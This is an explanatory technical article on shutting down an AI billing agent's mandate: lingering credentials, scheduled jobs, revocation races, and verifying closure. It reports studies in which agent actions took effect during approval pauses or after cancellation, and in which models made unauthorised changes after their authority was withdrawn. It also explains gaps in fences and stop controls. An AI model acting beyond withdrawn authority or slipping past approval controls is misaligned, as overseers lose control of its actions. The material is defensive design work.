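| Service account and its keys | Its own | They continue | Delete every key and the account |
| OAuth grant to another application | The person recorded as approving it | It continues | Withdraw that application's grant |
| Webhook | Usually the system that sends it | It usually continues | Delete it at the sender and change any shared secret |
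| Link open to anyone | The link itself | It continues | Disable the link |
| Published package | Whoever runs it | Installed copies continue | Revoke the publishing credential, withdraw the package and warn its users |

The firm can't search for all of these in one place. Deleting the agent's account in the identity system fully resolves almost none of the cases in the table, and several of the remedies need an administrator on another platform.

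### Kubernetes and deletion with the owner

Some systems do link objects to an owner and delete them when the owner is removed. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, does this with owner references. For example, it runs a task as a Job, which creates one or more Pods to do the work. Each Pod has a reference to its Job, so if an administrator deletes the Job, Kubernetes finds and deletes its Pods. HashiCorp Vault's token tree does something similar for credentials.

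An owner in Kubernetes is another object in the cluster. It isn't the person or agent that made the request, so deleting the billing agent's account wouldn't by itself delete its Jobs. But the firm could define an object that represents the mandate and make everything the agent creates refer to it:

```yaml
metadata:
  name: nightly-export
  ownerReferences:
    - apiVersion: firm.example/v1
      kind: Mandate
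      name: billing-migration
      uid: 3b8f6c1e-52d4-4a7b-9e10-6f2d8c4a7b91
      blockOwnerDeletion: true
```

On day 10, deleting `billing-migration` would then also remove the export. This works only if the export has the reference, so the firm should have the cluster reject any new object the agent creates without one.

Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes two ways to carry out the deletion. In foreground deletion, Kubernetes marks the mandate for deletion, deletes the dependents it knows about, and then deletes the mandate. In background deletion, the default, it deletes the mandate immediately and cleans up the dependents afterwards. Foreground deletion suits the end of a mandate better because the mandate stays visible during the cleanup.

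The mandate's disappearance doesn't prove that all its dependents are gone. Only dependents that Kubernetes has detected and that have `blockOwnerDeletion` set to true can delay the deletion. Kubernetes may not yet have detected a Job that the agent created during the deletion. Before deleting the mandate, the firm should therefore stop the agent from creating anything.

Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, and errors in references between them can have opposite results:

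- If the export names an owner in a different namespace, Kubernetes treats the owner as absent and may delete the export while the mandate is still running.
- If an object that belongs to the whole cluster names an owner inside a namespace, the garbage collector can't delete it at all.

Kubernetes reports either error as an `OwnerRefInvalidNamespace` event. Making the mandate a cluster-scoped object avoids both errors, since objects in any namespace may refer to it.

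An object can also have several owners, and Kubernetes deletes it only when all of them are gone. A Job that serves both billing and the audit would remain after the billing mandate ends, much as a shared agent keeps its authority under VERA if it has another valid path.

### Effects outside the cluster

Owner references don't cover anything outside the cluster. If a program in the cluster creates an internet address or an account with another company, Kubernetes has no general way to undo that, according to course notes from the training company KodeKloud. For these cases Kubernetes offers finalizers. A finalizer is a marker on an object that blocks its deletion until another program has done the cleanup and removed the marker.

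Suppose the export needs a service account in the new database. The firm could give the export a finalizer called `firm.example/database-account`, and deletion would go as follows:

1. An administrator deletes the export, directly or along with its mandate.
2. Kubernetes records the time of the request but keeps the export, because it has a finalizer.
3. A controller, which is a program that watches for such changes, connects to the database and deletes the service account.
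4. The controller removes the finalizer.
5. Kubernetes deletes the export.

According to Kubernetes' *Finalizers*, an administrator who deletes the export directly gets status code 202 ("Accepted"). A closing script that treats this as proof of deletion could report success while the database account still works.

If the database is offline, the controller can't do its work, so the export stays in a terminating state. Removing the finalizer by hand clears the export from the list but leaves the service account in the database. Kubernetes advises against this unless someone has done the cleanup another way. A stuck export is inconvenient, but it is a sign to the firm that something outside the cluster needs attention.

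The firm also has to anticipate each kind of outside effect and write or install a controller for it. It must add the finalizer before deletion begins, because Kubernetes doesn't accept new ones after that. If the billing agent creates an account by sending a command straight to the database, the cluster has no object for that account to which a finalizer could be attached. A controller also can't recall a report that someone has already downloaded.

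### From 17:00 to 02:00

The billing agent doesn't use Kubernetes, and none of the five things it left behind has an owner that the firm can delete. Suppose that at 17:00 on day 10, the firm revokes the agent's tokens, deletes its account, and does nothing else.

- **17:00.** The agent's calls fail. The sub-agent works only for billing, but it renewed its own 15-minute token at 16:55, and the databases check tokens locally.
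- **17:10.** The sub-agent's token expires, and the authorization server refuses to renew it. At four calls a second, the sub-agent has made 2,400 calls since the mandate ended. Its process may keep running and trying again.
- **During the evening.** The mail server continues through the 400 e-mails, which it accepted before 17:00. If somebody edits a report, the new database sends a webhook to the accounting system.
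- **02:00.** The nightly export starts. It logs in with the service account's key, which is still valid, and copies the day's new invoices. If this changes any reports, the webhook alerts the accounting system again.

Revoking the agent's access therefore stopped only the sub-agent's calls, and those ended ten minutes late. The service account and its key are unaffected, and the export and the webhook are still working nine hours after the mandate ended. The database's log records the export under the service account, so a search for the billing agent's name will find nothing after 17:00.

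If the firm had also deleted the service account at 17:00, the export would still have started at 02:00 but failed at the login. This would have prevented the unauthorised access, but the reports in the new database would have lacked that day's invoices. Readers who had just received an e-mail telling them to use the new database might not have noticed.

### Deletion or a new owner

The missing invoices show why the firm shouldn't simply delete everything an agent made. An opinion column in SC Media argues that shutting down all the agents that outlast the employee who created them is less safe than it seems, because one of them may support a critical process. Similarly, Tenable's *Ensure That There Are Only GCP-Managed Service Account Keys*, a security check for Google Cloud, warns that deleting service account keys may cut off the applications that use them.

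The problem grows with the number of jobs. The customer who asked about GitHub schedules expected to have between 1,000 and 2,000 repositories, some with several scheduled workflows. If schedules stopped whenever their creators left, staff would have to restart many by hand, and would probably restart some without checking whether anyone still needed them.

When a firm isn't sure whether an account or key is still in use, it can disable it before deleting it. AWS can't restore a deleted user or its access keys, but an administrator can block a user with a policy that denies every action and later remove the policy. One of AWS's example policies applies only between a start and an end date, which suits an employee who is away for two months. Using that version on an agent's account would be a mistake, because access would return on the end date without anyone deciding that it should.

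A disabled job should stay disabled for at least one full cycle before the firm concludes that nobody needs it. A week is enough for the nightly export, but three months could pass before anyone notices that a quarter-end job has stopped.

Anything the firm wants to keep needs a new owner. Microsoft lets an administrator add a co-owner to an orphaned flow, but a flow that failed because of the old owner's connections may keep failing until the co-owner repairs them. If a flow belongs to a larger package, which Microsoft calls a solution, an administrator can replace the owner outright. Scheduled and automated flows then run under the new owner's licence and count towards that person's usage limits, according to Microsoft's *Change owner of a solution flow*. The new owner of any other flow has to import an exported copy, and someone then has to make sure that the original no longer runs, or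 both may run.

A new owner also takes over whatever access the agent gave the job, and the agent may still have a copy of the key. If the head of billing wants to keep the nightly export, the handover should include four changes:

1. A named person in billing accepts responsibility for the export, and the firm records that the agent created it.
2. The new owner creates a new key for the service account, switches the export to it, and deletes all the old keys.
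3. An administrator reduces the service account's permissions to reading new invoices in the old database and writing them to the new one.
4. The head of billing sets a date on which the export will stop unless she renews it.

The key matters most because if the firm changes only the owner's name, its records will look correct while anyone with the old key can still log in. The webhook and the service account need the same decision. The export depends on the service account, so the firm has to keep or delete both together. If nobody will take responsibility for the export, the firm can disable it, compare the two databases after a week, and delete it if the missing invoices don't matter to anyone.

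## Stopping work already under way

The agent's 400 queued e-mails keep going out after 17:00 because the mail server checked the agent's token when each message arrived and does not check it again before sending. The nightly export, in contrast, requires a new login.

Many systems check a request once, on arrival, and carry it out later. Revoking a credential then blocks only the requests that arrive afterwards. If a credential is revoked at 17:00, a request that passed the check one second earlier can still change a database one second after 17:00, or three hours after if the queue is long.

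### When authorization has ended

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, separates three conditions that are easy to confuse:

- Future-use closure means that nobody can use the revoked permission to get another request authorised.
- Effect closure means that no request authorised earlier can still cause a forbidden effect. An effect is forbidden if it goes beyond what the authorization covered or if the owner's policy rejects it.
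- Quiescence means that all work under the permission has stopped.

Santos-Grueiro argues that authorization has ended when future-use closure and effect closure both hold. The firm doesn't need quiescence, because harmless work can continue. If the head of billing still wants readers to know where their reports are, the 400 e-mails aren't forbidden, and the mail server can keep sending them after the mandate ends. If she ended the project because the new database had failed, the e-mails would send readers to the wrong place. The firm therefore has to decide which effects it forbids before it can tell whether authorization has ended.

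It also has to find the last point at which anyone can still prevent the effect, which Santos-Grueiro calls the effect frontier. For an e-mail, this is roughly the moment when the firm's server hands the message to the recipient's server.

### The Kafka case

Apache Kafka passes messages between programs. Its servers, called brokers, store each message by appending it to a log, and access rules determine which programs may write to which log. Santos-Grueiro deleted such a rule and compared three points at which an administrator might consider the access closed:

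| What the administrator waits for | What could still happen |
|---|---|
| Kafka's report that it has deleted the rule | A broker that hadn't applied the deletion yet accepted a request and stored the message, in 10 of 10 trials |
| Every broker has applied the deletion | No broker authorised new requests, but a request authorised earlier still stored its message |
| Every broker has applied the deletion and earlier requests have finished | Neither of these |

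The middle row shows that future-use closure doesn't imply effect closure. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after a broker had authorised it, waited until every broker had applied the deletion, then let the request continue. The broker appended the message because the request had already passed its last permission check.

Santos-Grueiro's own first model of Kafka treated the middle row as sufficient. Its conclusion about the brokers was correct, but the model ended before a broker writes to the log. A formal proof can have the same gap, since it covers only the steps in the model.

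### Six paths from permission to effect

The study covers six such paths in four systems. In each, Santos-Grueiro delayed work after it was authorized, changed the permission or the facts it was based on, and then let the work proceed.

| System | What changed after the check | Forbidden effects | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Somebody added code to a proposal after its review | 25 of 25 | Name the reviewed version in the merge request |
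| NATS, repeated delivery | NATS delivered the same task twice | 10 of 10 | Give the task an ID so that a repeat has no effect |
| Kubernetes, changed object | A later step gave the object extra privileges | 25 of 25 | Check the final object |
| Kubernetes, withdrawn permission | An administrator removed the caller's permission | 30 of 30 | Check the permission again before storing the object |
| NATS, deleted messages | An administrator emptied the queue while a program was handling a message from it | 30 of 30 | Wait for that program to finish |
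| Kafka | An administrator deleted the access rule | 10 of 10 | Block old requests and wait for those already writing |

With the repairs, no forbidden effects occurred, and all the authorised work in the tests still finished. The tests don't show how often forbidden effects would occur in normal use, because Santos-Grueiro held each request at the vulnerable moment.

One of the three kinds of failure is a missing control, as in the GitHub tool that agents use through MCP. GitHub's own interface lets a caller name the exact version it reviewed, and blocks the merge if the code has changed since. The MCP tool didn't offer this option. In one complete run through that tool, the agent's side read one version and GitHub merged another.

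Rereading the version just before merging doesn't solve this, because somebody can change the code after the last reading. A program that uses only this tool has to either risk merging the wrong version or skip merges it should make.

The same loss occurs in other agent tools. Santos-Grueiro followed one control through each of 20 operations. The ordinary software libraries kept the control in all 20, but the agent tools kept it in only 11. In the other nine, the agent tools left it out twice, weakened it twice, and moved it to a different decision point five times. An agent may therefore be unable to make a request as safely as an ordinary program can.

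NATS, another messaging system, showed the second kind of failure, in which the records show no work although some is still under way. After an administrator emptied a queue, all its counters read zero, but NATS had already passed one message to a program, which went on to publish its result. The counters accurately covered what NATS stored but did not track the program. The Kafka failure is the third kind, in which the analysis stops before the effect.

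NATS's maintainers told Santos-Grueiro that this separation was intended, and discussions with GitHub and Kafka were still open when he submitted the paper. All the systems behaved as documented, so a firm can't expect an update to fix these problems.

### Effect Fence

A fence is a check at the point of effect that rejects everything still relying on withdrawn authority. Santos-Grueiro built one for Kafka, called Effect Fence, which also waits for writes that have already passed the check:

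1. When a broker authorises a request, the fence attaches the current version number of the permission.
2. When the request reaches the log, the fence checks that this number is still current. If it is, the fence lists the request as active until the write finishes.
3. When an administrator deletes the access rule, the fence retires the version number and refuses any request that has it.
4. The fence waits until no active request has the old number and every broker has confirmed the deletion since its last restart.
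5. It then reports that the access has ended.

Santos-Grueiro removed parts of the design to see which were necessary. Blocking new requests without waiting for old ones left the path open in all eight runs. Waiting once for old requests while the broker still admitted new ones had the same result.

The fence tracks only requests that used the deleted rule. When one of these requests was stuck for 1.5 seconds, unrelated writes finished in about half a second. A cruder version that waited for all writes to the broker delayed the unrelated writes too.

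The measured cost, compared with unmodified Kafka, was:

| | 32 programs writing at once | 128 programs writing at once |
|---|---|---|
| Messages stored per second | 18.9% fewer | 15.0% fewer |
| Time within which 99% of writes finish | 89.1 ms longer | 2.3 ms longer |

These are medians of 12 paired runs, which varied widely. With 128 programs, the change in messages stored ranged from a 42% loss to a 23% gain, so the true effect could be quite different. The fence usually reported success about 19 milliseconds after Kafka finished deleting the rule, but took around five seconds when a broker had just restarted.

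A stalled request delays the fence's report of success until the stall ends. In 120 trials with a stalled request, the fence never reported success early. An administrator would want an alarm when this happens, because skipping the wait would make the report false.

The fence has had one test deployment, with three brokers and a single log copied to each. The tests didn't cover network failures, changes to the set of brokers, or Kafka's transactions. Santos-Grueiro chose the six paths for variety, so they don't show how common such paths are. He also wrote both the models and the tests, and his checking software can verify a model but can't find a path that he left out of it. The Kafka result seems solid for the path he studied, but a firm would have to look for other paths in its own systems.

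### What "cancel" promises

Firms often try to stop an agent's work by cancelling it, which usually means sending another program a request to stop. The Model Context Protocol makes cancellation of a request in progress optional. To cancel, the client sends a notification with the request's ID and an optional reason. A notification gets no reply, so sending one doesn't confirm that the work stopped.

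Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) added an experimental way to handle longer work, in which the client polls a lasting record of the request's state. A later proposal moves the feature into an extension, also called *Tasks*, so that it can develop separately from the protocol. Under the extension, a server can answer a tool call with a reference to a task, and the client can later use `tasks/cancel` to ask the server to cancel it.

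A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol agents use to give each other tasks. Under its 2025 specification, the agent that received a task tries to cancel it when asked, but success isn't guaranteed because the task may already have finished.

In both protocols, the record of a task is separate from what the task does in other systems. If a cancelled task was creating a database account, the firm has to check the database to see whether the account exists.

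### Pauses and cancellations in agent frameworks

Agent toolkits have their own stop controls. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests these controls in six toolkits: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan wrote small test programs without a language model, so that only the toolkit could affect the result. Each program logged when an action took effect, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

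| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Pause for approval | In all five toolkits that can ask before acting, an action running in parallel took effect during the pause |
| Resuming after a pause | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action from before the pause. Three other toolkits didn't |
| Cancellation | In all five Python toolkits, a tool running on a separate thread took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation |
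| Timeout | In three toolkits, the action took effect after the reported timeout. The others varied |

CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for human review only after a tool has run.

A pause for approval can fail to stop an action because it suspends only one branch of the agent's work. Actions already started on other branches continue, and denying approval later can't reverse them. When Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause took effect during the pause. None of the 694 actions that came later or depended on the approval did.

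Khan argues that the documentation leads people to expect a stronger stop than they get. This is fair for anyone who reads that a toolkit pauses "graph execution" and takes that to mean the whole run. A toolkit's developers could reply that the approval was only meant to cover one branch, but Khan doesn't call the behaviour a bug.

Khan then had four language models plan tasks in LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the run was waiting for approval:

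| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

The overall rate of 18% comes from tests designed to produce the failure, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Khan chose the three tasks most likely to cause the failure, and his test program put the pause and the action on parallel branches, so the failure followed whenever a model proposed the relevant calls together. On customer service tasks from an independent benchmark, the two models he tested mostly made changes one at a time, though GPT-4o sometimes sent two at once. Neither model combined a harmless lookup with an action that needed approval. Newer models may behave differently, and a firm shouldn't depend on a model's behavior to make an approval work.

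Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each action before it happens. It enforces four rules:

- An action that needs approval waits until somebody decides.
- A rejected action stays rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- Each action happens at most once.
- After somebody cancels a run, SoundGate refuses all further actions from that run.

In 1,200 runs, no action that had to pass through SoundGate took effect during the pause. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each write. It controls only the actions that pass through it, so a tool that a developer forgets to connect stays uncontrolled unless the operating system blocks its other routes out. When Khan tested such blocks, a forgotten tool produced a visible error. Khan built SoundGate himself, so its results still need an outside check.

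### Binding, rechecking and fencing

Binding ties an approval to the exact thing somebody approved, as when a GitHub merge names the reviewed version. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the split may reflect that product more than agents in general.

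Binding an approval to a specific object doesn't help when somebody withdraws the approval but the object stays the same. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which rechecks authority when the change takes effect. The service making the change must find a single justification that meets every condition: the approval is still valid and names this exact change, the facts behind it still hold, any earlier steps are finished, and nobody has cancelled the work this change is part of.

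All these parts have to come from the same justification. Suppose approval A covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval B for it but later withdraws that approval. A service that checks each fact separately finds that A is valid and that the version number in B is current, so it allows a change to version 8 that no valid approval covers.

The service also has to do the check and the change as one indivisible operation, or somebody could withdraw the approval in between. When the approvals are in a different system from the data, one operation can't easily cover both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation that the approval system issues for one exact change. If somebody withdraws the approval later, the reservation still works until it expires. A short lifetime limits this risk but can make legitimate changes fail. In a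 test with 16 programs changing different records, about 96% of changes finished in time with a 100-millisecond lifetime, and all did with a one-second lifetime.

It might seem enough to tell the agent that its authority has changed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks, each run under two changes of authority, and instructed the models to act only while their approval held:

| Model | Unauthorised changes without a notice | With a notice | With a tool to look up the status |
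|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

A notice works well with the stronger models, but only if it arrives before the agent acts. In tests with LangChain, another toolkit, the approval or the data changed after the model had requested the write, and the model had no further turn to react. All 28 writes went through, but the service refused all 28 when the recheck was in place.

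Agents could still do useful work after a change was refused. In a set of coding tasks, agents that found their approval for production had been withdrawn mostly published to a test environment instead, for which they had separate permission. Santos-Grueiro's software for choosing a complete justification took about 50 milliseconds per operation, on average less than a millisecond longer than a more direct program that did the same recheck.

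Rechecking is weakest where the service can't perform the check and the action as a single step. In those cases, the firm needs a fence that also accounts for work that has already passed its last check.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | An effect that differs from the approved one | An approved effect whose approval somebody has withdrawn |
| Rechecking | An effect whose approval no longer holds | Work between the check and the effect, unless they are one operation |
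| Fencing | Everything that relies on the old authority, up to the point of effect | Anything that reaches its effect by another route |

### The 400 e-mails

An ordinary mail server doesn't check whether a mandate is still valid before it sends each message. The firm could keep the agent's e-mails in a queue of its own, and have a small program release them to the mail server one at a time. For each message, the program would do the following:

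```
as one indivisible step:
    refuse if the message's mandate number is out of date
    refuse if the text or recipient differs from the approved version
    add the message to the "sending" list
send the message and wait for the recipient's server to accept it
remove the message from the "sending" list
```

At 17:00, the firm changes the mandate number. The program then rejects every message that still has the old number. The firm waits for the "sending" list to empty before it records that the e-mails have stopped.

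Suppose that two of the 400 messages are on their way at 17:00, and that the agent changed the link in 30 of the others after the head of billing approved the text. The remedies then give different results:

| Control | E-mails sent after 17:00 | Whether the firm knows when the last one has gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | Only if somebody watches the queue |
| Binding alone | 370 | Only if somebody watches the queue |
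| Rechecking before each message | 2 | No |
| The program above | 2 | Yes, when the "sending" list is empty |

Rechecking can't stop the last two, because the recipient's server belongs to another organisation and the firm can't combine its check and the delivery in a single operation. The fence can't stop them either, but the firm knows which two they are.

If the program crashes while sending, a message may stay on the list even though the recipient already has it. Resending it could produce a duplicate, but deleting it could mean the recipient never hears about the move. Somebody should check the mail server's log before deciding.

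A firm that has built none of this can still have an administrator hold or delete the queued messages at 17:00. The administrator must know which messages belong to the mandate, which is difficult if the agent sent them under the head of billing's name. Labelling each message with the mandate when the agent creates it takes very little work and lets the administrator identify the right ones.

No remedy can undo an effect that has already happened. If the two e-mails give the wrong address, the firm can send a correction, but readers may already have acted on the original. Santos-Grueiro counts a forbidden effect as a violation even if somebody reverses it later.

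A correction is a compensating action, separate from the original and with its own risks. It needs its own text and approval, and the billing agent no longer has permission to write to those readers, so someone who does has to send it. Restoring a report the agent has overwritten is also a compensating action. It means writing to the database again, and whoever restores the backup has to check that nobody has made legitimate changes to the report since the agent overwrote it.

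## Closing a mandate and checking that it is closed

Pillar Security's *Untracked Agent Decommissioning*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, describes a retired pilot agent whose workload identity, MCP connections and nightly task stay active for months afterwards. To avoid this, a firm has to apply its controls in a sensible order and be able to tell when it has finished.

### The steps in order

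When the billing agent's mandate ends, the firm should do the following:

1. **Stop new grants.** The authorization server refuses to issue or renew tokens for the mandate, and other systems stop letting the agent create accounts, schedule jobs or start sub-agents. Otherwise the agent could replace whatever the firm cancels later. A token or account dated after this step shows that it failed.
2. **Fence the points of effect.** The databases and the e-mail program start rejecting everything that relies on the mandate. The fence comes before revocation because revocation can take minutes to reach every service and doesn't affect work that a service has already accepted. If a log shows a change under the old mandate after this point, the fence has a gap.
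3. **Revoke the credentials.** A fence protects only the systems that have one, and a credential may also work somewhere that nobody thought of. The step has failed if the authorization server still reports a token as active or an old key can still log in.
4. **List what the agent created.** The list can be reliable now because the agent can no longer add to it. The firm needs it before deleting anything, since deleting an account can destroy the evidence of what that account made. If something unlisted turns up in a later log, the list was incomplete.
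5. **Delete, finish or reassign each item.** This needs the whole list, because items depend on each other. Deleting the service account first would break the export. Mistakes show up as programs that stop unexpectedly, or as a reassigned job that still logs in with its old key.
6. **Test that the old credentials fail.** Staff can reopen access by accident while they reassign items, so the test has to follow that work. An old credential that still works is a clear failure.
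7. **Keep the logs.** The firm starts copying logs at step 1 and stores the final copy, with the test results, where routine cleanup can't delete it. A failure here may go unnoticed until an investigator finds an account number that no longer matches any name.

In an emergency, the firm should start the first three steps together and not delay revocation because a fence is slow to install.

Kovrr, a software vendor, recommends a gentler order in a blog post of August 2026. The firm running the agent freezes new work, lets work in progress finish, redirects any traffic that still arrives, and only then revokes the credentials. This suits a planned retirement when the firm wants all the remaining work done. It is a poor choice if the firm suspects misuse, because the agent's credentials keep working until the last step. A fence can give much of the same benefit by allowing a fixed list of approved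 work, such as the e-mails that the head of billing still wants to send.

Some triggers need attention before step 1. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Stopping the agent would start the task, so somebody has to disable the task first. Revoking a credential that the agent needs to send the signal could also start the task. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

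### Deciding about each item

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, also recommends isolating suspect items and recording what came from what before deleting anything. Beyond accounts and jobs, its list of things to trace includes the agent's memory, summaries of that memory, search indexes, workflow rules, cached plans and anything the agent sent outside. According to the survey, the studies behind this recommendation motivate it but don't prove it.

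Memory is easy to overlook because notes don't themselves grant access. But if the billing agent wrote in a shared store that invoices may go to the new database, another agent could read the note a month later and use its own permissions to act on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that an agent's journal entries can outlast the record they were based on. The firm should therefore check shared notes too, and archive or correct those that describe permissions nobody has any more.

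Some items can't be deleted because the firm still owes something. Revocation stops new use of an agent's authority, but as *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) points out, it doesn't erase a purchase or promise that the other side has already accepted. If the billing agent had ordered extra storage from a supplier, the firm would still have to pay, and a person would have to take over the order.

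The firm should also tell outsiders who dealt with the agent that its mandate has ended. Under the common law of agency, a principal can remain bound by a former agent's acts if others reasonably believe the agent still has authority. How far courts will apply this to software is unclear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes governing AI agents through private law, argues that the document revoking an agent's authority determines the legal position of anything the agent attempts afterwards, whichever technical control stopped it. A notice should therefore state exactly when the mandate ended.

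### Testing old credentials

An error message is weak evidence that old access has ended, because a service can make the requested change and still return an error. In the audit of PORTICO, the program that closes an agent's permissions after each step, Santos-Grueiro replayed an old handle and then checked whether anything had changed by reading a separate file that PORTICO didn't use. The firm can run a similar check by trying to write a harmless test record with the old key and then looking for the record in the database.

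When the firm tests an old credential, it should send an identical request with a valid credential at about the same time. If the old credential fails and the valid one works, the old access has probably ended at that service. If both fail, the service may be offline, and the firm has to repeat the test. With six old credentials and three services, this takes 18 tests. Afterwards the firm should destroy any copies of the old credentials kept for testing.

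Checking the logs continues the test over time. In *AI Agents Retire Too*, Boyu Wang (2026), writing for a company that sells a gateway for agents, says that after a successful retirement the logs should show no successful traffic from the agent, and its old credentials should appear only in failed logins. Each failed login is worth investigating, because something is still trying to use the credential, possibly a job that the list missed.

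### What to record from the first day

The list in step 4 is only as good as the records the firm has kept since day 1. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a firm record each agent's owner, purpose, environment and permitted tools before it issues any credentials. Their registration record adds details such as the creation time, the issuer, the agent's memory stores and whether it may start sub-agents. They also recommend a new approval when an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes, since either can widen what the agent can do without changing its code.

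The things the agent makes need records too. For the nightly export, the record might be:

```json
{
  "item": "nightly-invoice-export",
  "location": "https://new-db.firm.example",
  "mandate": "billing-migration",
  "created_by": "billing-agent",
  "created_at": "2026-11-06T14:20:00Z",
  "runs_as": "invoice-export-account",
  "relies_on": [["billing-migration"]],
  "owner": "head-of-billing",
  "ends": "2026-11-10T17:00:00Z"
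}
```

The creator tag lets the firm find the export even though it runs under another account's name. It also lets the database fence off the mandate by rejecting every account that belongs to it. The service account's key doesn't show that the account came from the billing mandate, so a fence that checks only the agent's tokens would let the export through at 02:00.

The owner is a person who can decide what happens to the item. The end date should default to the end of the mandate, so anyone who wants the item to last longer has to say so. If the system that runs the job enforces this date, a forgotten item stops by itself.

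The database or a gateway should write these records when it creates the item, and should refuse to create anything without them. Agents don't keep such records reliably. In a test by Choi and colleagues in which models kept their own notes on delegations, Qwen solved 24 of 32 pairs of cases where the relevant change was a revocation, but only 14 of 32 where it was an expiry. With an exact record, it solved all 32 in both groups.

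Even good records will have gaps, for example where an agent worked in a system that doesn't support tags. The firm can estimate the size of the gap by making a second search without the records, such as going through each system's logs for the agent's credentials. If the records contain n₁ items, the logs reveal n₂, and m appear in both, then an estimate of the total is

```
n₁ × n₂ / m
```

Suppose the firm finds 12 items in its records and 10 in its logs, with 8 in both. It has found 14 different items, and the estimated total is 15, so it has probably missed about one. The estimate assumes that the two searches miss items independently. In practice, both are likely to miss whatever the agent did in an outside company's system, so the firm may have missed more.

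### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, from September 2026, defines "closed" as root-scoped quiescence, a condition that software can check. A root is a source of authority, such as the head of billing's grant to the billing agent. It reaches quiescence when nothing more can take effect under its authority and the firm can account for whatever took effect during the shutdown. Unlike quiescence in Santos-Grueiro's sense, root-scoped quiescence lets work continue under valid authority from another root.

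Each root has a version number, much like the mandate number in the e-mail program. The shutdown begins with a **cut**, a single entry in a central record that retires the current version. The same entry fixes a list of every system the mandate's work can reach and a list of messages sent on its authority but not yet accounted for. After the cut, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under the old version, but work authorised earlier can still go through.

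Each system in the inventory where that work could take effect stops it by installing a **fence** after verifying the cut. Suppose the new database installs its fence 40 seconds after the cut. It could accept 160 more writes in that time from an agent that writes four times a second. Zhu and Wang allow these writes, but the database must issue a receipt for each one showing that it was accepted before the fence. Only the order of events in the database's own log matters, so the clocks of different systems don't have to agree.

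The firm also needs a **record of the authority each item relies on**. This is the `relies_on` field in the export's record, and it is a list of lists because authority can combine in two ways:

- `[["billing"], ["audit"]]` means that either mandate is enough. The shared sub-agent's access to the new database is like this.
- `[["finance", "legal"]]` means that the item needs both approvals, and loses its authority if either ends.

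The record also shows which of the alternative mandates a task is currently using. A task using the billing mandate doesn't switch to the audit mandate automatically. For it to switch, a system has to make a new authorization decision, confirm that the remaining operation is the same and has no wider effects, and issue a receipt for the switch. Recording authority for each task would also let the database refuse the shared sub-agent's 40 leftover billing checks, because they would still be recorded as billing work.

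Finally, the firm **matches sent and received messages**. At 17:05, the new database could have no alerts waiting to go out, and the accounting system none to process, while one alert is still on the network between them. Each message therefore has an ID, and the firm has to find exactly one outcome for each: a listed item accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired. Comparing totals isn't enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

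More formally, let `a` be the retired version of the root's authority, `c` the cut, and `f_p` the fence at system `p`. Let `x < y` mean that x happened before y. The root is quiescent if

```
for every system p in the inventory where work can take effect:
    c < f_p
    every action k under a that was unfinished at c, or that p accepted
        later, satisfies k < f_p and has a receipt
    p accepts no action under a after f_p

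every item that relied on a
    has ended, or
    has only actions with receipts left to complete, or
    now relies on valid authority that doesn't include a

IDs of messages sent = IDs listed at the cut = IDs with a known outcome
```

A verifier, which is separate from the program that runs the shutdown, then gives one of three verdicts:

```
NOT CLOSED    if the evidence shows any item, message or action
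              that breaks these conditions
CANNOT TELL   otherwise, if any evidence is missing, out of date
              or contradictory
CLOSED        otherwise
```

The order matters because a known problem remains a problem even if other evidence is missing. Neither a timeout nor a statement from the agent that it has stopped changes either of the first two verdicts to "closed". The firm can decide to accept "cannot tell", but it still has to record that verdict.

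### Why some systems can't be certified

Zhu and Wang prove that an outside observer can't reliably certify a system that exposes neither its state nor a fence. Suppose the billing agent used an outside company's charting service, and the firm can neither see what the service has scheduled nor make it reject old work. There are two possible situations:

- In the first, the service has nothing left to do for the agent.
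- In the second, it has one delayed task that will use the old authority next week.

By assumption, everything the firm can observe is the same in both situations, so any method of reaching a verdict, even one that uses chance, must behave the same way in both. If the method can answer "closed", it will sometimes be wrong in the second situation. If it never answers "closed", it will miss that the mandate is closed in the first. The only safe verdict in either situation is "cannot tell".

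The argument is sound, but it applies only if the assumption holds. The firm doesn't need to see inside the charting service if the delayed task can act only by calling the firm's own database, because a fence there will reject the call. Zhu and Wang also accept expiry as evidence if the system has a trustworthy clock and a known limit on clock errors and delays. If the firm has good reason to think the service is probably idle, the proof doesn't rule out acting on that reason, but it does rule out calling it a certificate.

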